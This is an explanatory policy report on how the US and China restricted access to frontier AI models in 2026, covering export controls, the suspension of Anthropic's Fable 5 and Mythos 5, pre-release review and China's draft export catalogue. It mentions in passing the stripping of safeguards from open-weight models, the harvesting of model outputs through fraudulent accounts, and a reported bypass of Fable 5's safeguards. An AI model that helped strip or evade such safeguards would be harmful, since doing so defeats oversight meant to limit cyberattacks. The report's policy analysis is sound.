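# National controls on access to frontier AI models and their effect on international safety cooperation

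## What governments control when they restrict an AI model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, nearly all in the United States (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and China (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI). Until 2026 these companies largely decided who could use their models, but that year governments began to decide too. In June the United States used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline, and in October China proposed limits on exporting its own leading models. A country's access regime is its full set of rules on who may obtain or use a model.

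A government's ability to restrict access to an AI model depends on whether users have its weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and modify the model, while everyone else has to send requests to a machine that runs it.

### How a model reaches its users

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested one for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and ran the model on its own servers without sending any queries to Z.ai.

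Developers who publish a model's weights permanently lose the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards (the features that limit harmful use) as weaknesses emerge, control who uses the model, and withdraw it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost of removing them at a few thousand dollars in computing. It adds that users can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products, which makes its origin hard to trace.

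The use of open-weight models has practical limits. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the most capable ones can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity. Some developers also attach conditions. Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Such a licence gives the developer grounds to sue but no way to switch the model off.

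Most leading American models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and offers the model only as a service. Customers use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers. They hold only an account and the text the model returns. Because every request passes through machines the developer controls, the developer can watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, close accounts or retire the model. But ending access does not retrieve outputs that users have already collected. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American frontier models and replicate their capabilities.

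Installing a model on somebody else's servers falls between these two cases. A bank that cannot let its data leave its premises may want the model in its own data centre, or a developer may let a foreign cloud company host the model closer to customers there. The end user still only sends requests, but the weights sit on hardware that the developer does not own. Encryption and expiring software keys can keep the host from copying or running them freely. Whether the developer can withdraw the model later depends on how well those protections work, on the contract, and ultimately on the courts and government of the country where the servers are. The developer of an open-weight model lacks even this much control. Outside cloud companies host Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models, and a host that already has the weights can keep serving them whatever the Chinese government decides, though it can cut off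 its own customers.

A developer can also limit a release to chosen organisations. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies and institutions for securing their software, under the name Project Glasswing. Such recipients normally get API access without the weights, so the developer can end their access as easily as it can close any other account. Some recipients get more access than the public does. To measure Mythos Preview's full capability, CAISI tested it without its system-level safeguards, the filters that surround a model.

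### Where a state can step in

The earliest point at which a government can restrict a model is before release. It can ask or order the developer to submit the model for pre-release testing by a government or outside body, and it can delay or forbid the release. This is the only point at which a government has complete control over an open-weight model. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means", and infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

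Kimi K3 also shows that a model can be released in two stages. Moonshot opened it as a hosted service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, the British and American institutes published their joint test results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Until it published the weights, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model, or Beijing could have told it to.

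Governments usually control transfers across the border through export licences, which give permission to send a controlled item or technology to a foreign recipient. Whether a licence is required may depend on the item, the destination or the recipient. Sending a file of controlled model weights to a server abroad is fairly clearly an export. API access is less clearly one, since the weights stay at home and only text crosses the border. US export rules generally exempt technology that is already public, so they hardly cover open-weight models. The controls also apply only to outgoing transfers. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so American firms need a licence to send it controlled technology, but the listing does not prevent them from downloading Zhipu's weights.

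A state can also restrict access based on the user's nationality. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents are exempt. The rule can apply to an AI company's own engineers, so a researcher in San Francisco on a work visa may need a licence to handle technology that some colleagues can handle without one.

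The last point of control is entry to a state's own market. A government sets conditions for offering a model on its territory, such as registration, testing or content rules, and can fine or exclude those who ignore them. Webster calls China's rules for generative AI services hosted inside the country "unusually well developed". Countries without frontier developers also have this power. They can use it to keep a model out, but not to obtain one that another government withholds, and it does little to stop someone from downloading weights and running them privately.

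Whichever point a government chooses to control, its rules must define which models they cover. Many use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Training compute is attractive mainly because developers can estimate it before training ends, but it is a rough proxy for capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) about 5.8 × 10^24. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but if it is roughly right, Kimi K2.5 used about one-eightieth of the compute. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would then cover only Grok 4, even though the two models scored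 about the same on Epoch's index of overall capability.

### Why governments acted in 2026

Governments had most of these powers well before 2026. They began using them on AI models mainly because of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026.

AISI tested the model soon afterwards. One set of tests used capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. According to the summary in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. The other test, "The Last Ones", simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was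 the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The simulation is easier than a real attack because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Even so, UK AISI says that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began and prompted international warnings. The ability then spread quickly. UK AISI and CAISI reported that by the time of their joint test in July, four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated attack, the best in seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten.

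That last result raises a second concern, the spread of cheap Chinese open-weight models through the American economy. The two House committees opened their investigation of this spread the month Mythos Preview appeared. Their report cites a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Restricting an American model only delays access to its capabilities if a Chinese developer will soon publish a model with the same ones.

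### How far Chinese models trail American ones

How much time a restriction gains depends on the gap between the best American and Chinese models, and published estimates of that gap range from a couple of weeks to nine months. The most careful estimates come from three organisations. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it finds when the leading American model last scored within one point of the best Chinese model then available. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited Epoch AI's average of seven months in testimony to the House Select Committee in April. CAISI uses its own set of tests, some of them unpublished, and matches each Chinese model to the American model that performs most like it. AISI uses a similar method but measures only hacking ability.

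| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US models, overall | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, overall | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, overall | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, overall | June 2026 | About 6 months |
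| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, hacking | June 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and earlier closed models, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |

The comparison of open with closed models belongs here because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary partly because of the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI gets four months by counting an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The lag can also be calculated from the average gap in scores, which was 8 index points in early 2026. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, which makes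 the lag roughly seven months.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that irregular release dates also make it harder to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. A Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models, and the lag depends on which one the analyst counts from. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is eight months if counted from GPT-5 and five if counted from Gemini 3 Pro. The blogger prefers to fit smooth curves to both countries' results and compare those.

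The choice of tests also matters, because developers can tune a model to well-known public tests. Epoch notes evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in CAISI's testing than in DeepSeek's own technical report, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written.

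Percentages give the smallest gaps. Stanford's AI Index put the difference at 2.7%, as The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave around 3%. Percentages are also the least informative measure, because strong models score close together near the top of easy tests. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On a test of rewriting whole programs in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%.

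The lowest estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models followed the release of Kimi K3. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that the model had overturned the conventional lag of six to eight months. The article's headline puts the new gap at a couple of weeks, and the article draws on a ranking in which only two American models, both very recent, stood above Kimi K3. The ranking does not show how far ahead those two were. They and their peers were far ahead in hacking, at least. UK AISI and CAISI gave the models 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and asked for working exploits. The most serious outcome was running code of the attacker's choice, which the strongest American models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 on none.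 In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, put the overall lag at no less than four months, with a median guess of six.

A reasonable estimate of China's lag behind the United States in mid-2026 is therefore six months, give or take two, for overall capability and four to seven months for hacking. Both figures describe released models. American companies sometimes hold back their strongest systems, so the lag behind their best unreleased systems is probably greater. The future trend is uncertain. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, raised the possibility in late November of a lag of up to nine months, as chip controls and a crackdown on copying from American models take effect.

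The House Homeland Security Committee takes the opposite view for cybersecurity, where it says the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds". Its evidence is a September 2026 report by an American developer that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The five months from April to September fall within the lag of four to seven months that AISI had already found. The model's capability matters more than the timing, because AISI had cautioned in July that its figures could not predict whether open models would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview made. By the developer's account one now has, at least in building exploits. In June the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had argued for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are (CNAS, 2026). On that view,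 a steady five-month lag is little reassurance when anyone can download a model as capable as one that Anthropic would not release to the public.

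## How the United States reviews and restricts model releases

The United States first tried to control exports of frontier models in January 2025, more than a year before Mythos Preview. In its last days in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with advanced chips but also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with about five times that many operations and Kimi K2.5 with far fewer than 10^26.

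According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, the licence requirement barred anyone from exporting covered model weights to China, Russia or other countries under US arms embargoes. In the rest of the world, only companies headquartered in the United States or a close ally could store the weights, in data centres that met strict security standards. Open-weight models were exempt, so the rule did not stop developers from posting weights online for anyone to download.

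The control on weights hardly took effect. In May 2025, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the policy since then as non-enforcement.

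The Diffusion Rule was public and applied to every developer, but it governed only model weights. It did not cover customers abroad who sent requests to a model on an American server. When the government returned to export controls in June 2026, it used a private letter to one company, and that letter did cover such customers.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The letter came ten days after a much milder executive order. After Mythos Preview, people in Washington had discussed compulsory approval of new models, which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls "an FDA for AI". The technology industry objected even to a voluntary review. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and other technology leaders. The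 loudest complaint was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. Some also worried that a voluntary review could lead to mandatory licensing. Twelve days after the cancellation, President Trump signed a version that cut the government's period of access from 90 days to 30.

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". The order does not define the term or set a compute threshold. As Lawfare points out, it also moves the decision into the security establishment, whereas CAISI, a civilian body, had previously run most of the government's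 testing.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, and can work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

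The government gets access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to those trusted partners. Many accounts describe the period as 30 days before public release, but a developer that follows the order shows its model to the government first, then to selected partners, and only then to the public. The order doesn't limit how long the model stays with the partners, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

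Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part and no standard that a model must meet. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service said the review could miss risks if major developers don't participate, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find them.

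### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026, a week after the order. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while a small number of Project Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer, for defensive security work. The voluntary framework did not exist yet, but Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that US officials, the UK AISI and private testers had helped it probe Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch.

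Shortly after the launch, the government learned that Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to do some security work that its safeguards should have blocked. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's account with that of Sacks, who called the result close to a working cyber weapon. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when Anthropic refused. Anthropic called the finding narrow and minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that all eight other models it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most worrying result.

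Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. Members asked about a press report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said that assessing models was CAISI's job. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested its safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, since strong safeguards can still have a weakness. Anthropic named the models it had used for comparison, but Kessler gave no technical detail that an outsider could check.

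The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including deemed exports inside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

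Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. BIS uses it to tell a company privately that a transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. Kessler told the committee that such letters also do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Commerce had sent them fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular buyers. According to Just Security, the breadth of the Anthropic letter was unprecedented.

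The order did not bar Americans from using either model, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. A developer can usually tell roughly where a request comes from, but the order also covered foreign citizens inside the United States, unless they were permanent residents. Anthropic could not build a citizenship check in an evening, and every mistake risked a penalty. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including, by its own description, hundreds of millions of people with access to Fable 5. Its other models stayed online.

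The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that this could lock out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

The models came back in stages. On June 26, after daily talks, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to listed organisations and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his determination that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but presumably returned first because its users were few and known to the government.

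Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. According to 9to5Mac, his letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future releases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the June 26 letter had also mentioned such protocols, "without elaborating".

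Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant ways around the safeguards and to set aside computing power for government testing.

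Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, after an absence of about eighteen days. Only a set of American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other partners, including those abroad.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick cited that risk in the letter, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

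The military intelligence regulation covers a short list of countries, including China and Russia, while the order applied to foreign nationals of every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that concern.

A more basic question is whether anything left the country, since a customer in Toronto who uses Fable 5 only exchanges text with Anthropic's servers. To control this as an export, Commerce has to show that the exchange releases the model's technology to the customer.

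Its own past guidance is against it. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies have relied on them for years, and BIS still has them on its website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that merely being able to get at a technology does not count as a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. Members would hardly have needed the bill if BIS already had that power. (A separate rule from November 2026 deals with the remote use of chips.)

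Commerce has two possible replies. One relies on distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If users can copy much of a model this way, giving them access resembles transferring the model itself. According to the Harvard essay, this argument probably would not succeed in court. The essay compares it with how the rules treat ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but giving the runnable version to a foreign national inside the United States is not a deemed export.

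The other reply is about what the model produces. Export rules define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. Rozenshtein thinks this definition arguably covers some of an AI model's answers, such as instructions that would help an adversary carry out a cyberattack. That could justify controlling dangerous answers, but the letter covered the models as a whole. To defend a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. That argument depends on how serious the bypass was, which is disputed.

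The government's legal authority looks strongest over model weights. A control on weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's engineers but none of its customers. The models went offline because the order also covered remote use, where the government's authority looks weakest.

Other statutes do not fit much better. The law behind most US financial sanctions gives the president broad powers over foreign transactions, but Congress exempted "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify. Commerce could instead add a class of models to its published control list. Mayer Brown suggests using an existing holding category for new technologies, which would at least let every developer know which models are controlled. Any licensing scheme for weights would also raise free-speech questions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says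 it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building in free-speech protections anyway.

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the judge with little to decide. If so, the government could issue another such directive without a court having ruled on whether it is legal, and the next developer to receive such a letter will face the same choice between obeying within hours and risking prosecution.

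### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 without receiving such a letter. It had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch. On June 26, the day Lutnick granted Mythos 5 a partial reprieve, the company announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing the model first to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch. According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), the company said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default but considered it the best way to reach wider release.

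The restriction lasted about two weeks. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The government also began to take over choosing early users. Until then, Anthropic had picked the partners for Project Glasswing and OpenAI had picked those for Daybreak, its own security programme. In mid-July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order had called for. CNBC's sources said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving which companies get new models early (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases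 rest entirely with the companies".

Officials finished the voluntary framework around the August 1 deadline and went over it with selected companies on August 4, but did not publish it. Public knowledge of it comes mainly from people at those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer limits its own employees' access to the model, keeps it in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies share the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

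The framework does not cover open-weight models, and neither did the Diffusion Rule. The framework's terms place no restrictions on these models once they are released. This spares American developers of open models, who lobby hard on the issue, but it leaves out models that nobody can recall after a mistake.

In early August, it was also unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In October, Conner (2026) still asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

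The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the text on August 7 and then sued for it, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It also sought the list of trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme. In September, it narrowed its request under an agreement with the government. On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them. One is a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

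The government withheld that document under three Freedom of Information Act exemptions, which cover classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and internal or privileged government communications. The third is an odd exemption to claim for rules that officials had already discussed with industry.

There are good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. If developers knew the test questions, they could train their models to pass, and a detailed list of dangerous capabilities might help attackers. Those reasons do not apply to how a covered model is defined, which officials decide, or how they choose trusted partners. This information was still unpublished in early November, three months after the framework was finished.

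### The dispute over de facto licensing

Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in an article published there that these steps together amount to a licensing system in practice, though he concedes that no single step creates one. In his view, the administration now decides what standards the most advanced models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them, and no statute gives it that power. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same conclusion by June 26, when *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto regime of involuntary preapproval.

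The government responds that participation is voluntary. The order explicitly disclaims licensing, and its framework excludes open models and probably many companies with less advanced systems. On this account, the Anthropic letter was an emergency response to a specific flaw, and the response ended once the company had fixed the flaw. OpenAI agreed to a request. A mandatory scheme would need a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress, and courts would quickly stop one that had neither, according to another Just Security article. A Semafor columnist doubted that the secrecy hides much, since the government's methods for assessing these models are at an early stage.

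Kessler's testimony is the strongest evidence against the claim that the system is voluntary. A congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward. He answered that developers who do not follow the process set out in the June order know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" for restricting their models. A company is not choosing freely when it hears this from the head of the export control agency, weeks after a Commerce Department letter led a competitor to switch off its best models.

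Even so, the term "licensing" fits GPT-5.6 better than Fable 5. OpenAI showed its model to the government, held it back on request and launched it widely once officials agreed, as a licence applicant would. Anthropic did not need permission to release Fable 5 on June 9, and what happened to it three days later was closer to a product recall.

In one respect, the arrangement is harder on developers than a licence, because a licence holder knows what conditions it has met and has a document to rely on. The government had tested Fable 5 for weeks before its launch, but this gave Anthropic no protection afterwards. The company says it accepts the government's right to block unsafe models under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

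Critics also fear that officials will use such broad discretion to reward friends and punish enemies. Anthropic had reason to suspect this, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk in February and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive. Rozenshtein noted at the time that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking ability. But two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so hostility to Anthropic cannot explain the whole policy. It may explain why the government threatened Anthropic with prosecution but only made a request of OpenAI.

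All the evidence for de facto licensing comes from two companies over about six weeks in June and July. It supports a narrower claim than Conner's, that the administration can delay a closed frontier model from a leading American developer and that those developers now behave as if they need its consent. Whether this becomes a lasting system depends partly on Congress. Conner wants a law that would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. He regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such a law.

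## How China's rules on exporting AI models work

Chinese law divides control over AI models between different government bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees models that companies offer to the public in China. The ministries of commerce and of science and technology decide which technologies may be exported. The domestic rules date from 2023, but the export rules for frontier models are new and mostly still a draft. Unlike the American framework, the draft is public and has detailed numerical criteria, so developers can estimate in advance whether a model will need a licence.

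### Filing a model for use at home

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. Officials interpret that condition broadly enough to include general-purpose chatbots, and in practice providers complete both steps before launch. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing.

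The assessment is mostly about content. A technical document from February 2024 requires providers to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including inciting subversion, discrimination and leaking trade secrets. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Another set of at least 500 questions covers sensitive subjects that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of them.

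China's filing rules cover only models offered to the public in China, so a developer could train a model there and sell it only to foreigners without filing. Completing the filing does not give a developer the right to export the model, because that right depends on a separate list.

### The export catalogue and Announcement No. 48

China's commerce and science ministries have revised the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export several times since 2001. One part lists technologies that nobody may export, and a much longer part lists technologies whose export is restricted. The ministries can add a technology to either part on grounds such as national security, the public interest or human health. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has translated the July 2025 version as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from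 Export*.

China's regulations on technology imports and exports set out a two-stage process for getting permission to export a restricted technology. The exporter first applies to the commerce ministry, which reviews the technology together with the science ministry and has 30 working days to decide. If they approve, the exporter receives a letter of intent and may begin substantive negotiations with the foreign buyer. After signing a contract, the exporter applies for the licence, and the commerce ministry has another 15 working days to decide. The official deadlines add up to nine weeks, not counting the negotiations.

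On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI (large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing), 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The same day, the state broadcaster's news service, CCTV News (央视新闻), published a Commerce Ministry spokesperson's answers about the proposal as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The ministries would ban the export of 14 of the technologies and restrict the other 26. The spokesperson said that the revision was routine and not aimed at any country, and that companies could still export the vast majority of AI technologies freely.

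The public had until November 15 to comment on the technologies, thresholds and exemptions. According to *Beijing's Turn* (2026), by the explainer site Token Runner, the ministry had published neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue when the site checked the ministry's pages on October 28. Until a final version takes effect, the new entries do not require anyone to get a licence, and the ministries can still change the thresholds.

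### The duty to register

The announcement immediately required companies to register on a commerce ministry website before exporting any technology on the draft list. The requirement began on October 16, lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and covers exports that were already under way.

The announcement requires a company to register when it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, when it licenses technology from China for use abroad, or when the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity. The ministry can require registration in other cases by issuing a notice. None of the three situations covers a foreign engineer working for a Chinese developer in Beijing, whereas US law would treat the equivalent case in San Francisco as a deemed export.

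The change-of-control provision follows a dispute over Manus, a Chinese-developed AI agent. Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, recounts that Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in summer 2025 and that Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's investment security reviewers prohibited the purchase in April 2026. A company in the same position today would have to register before a foreign owner gained control of its technology, which would give officials earlier warning.

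The registration form covers the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the deal. Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. As Token Runner points out, registration is not a licence. The announcement sets no waiting period and no grounds for refusing a registration. Read literally, it requires only registration even for technologies that the ministries propose to ban, unless another Chinese law forbids the export. A company would still take a risk by telling the ministry that it was about to export something the ministry plans to prohibit. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week, according to a state-media account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

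### Which models the draft restricts

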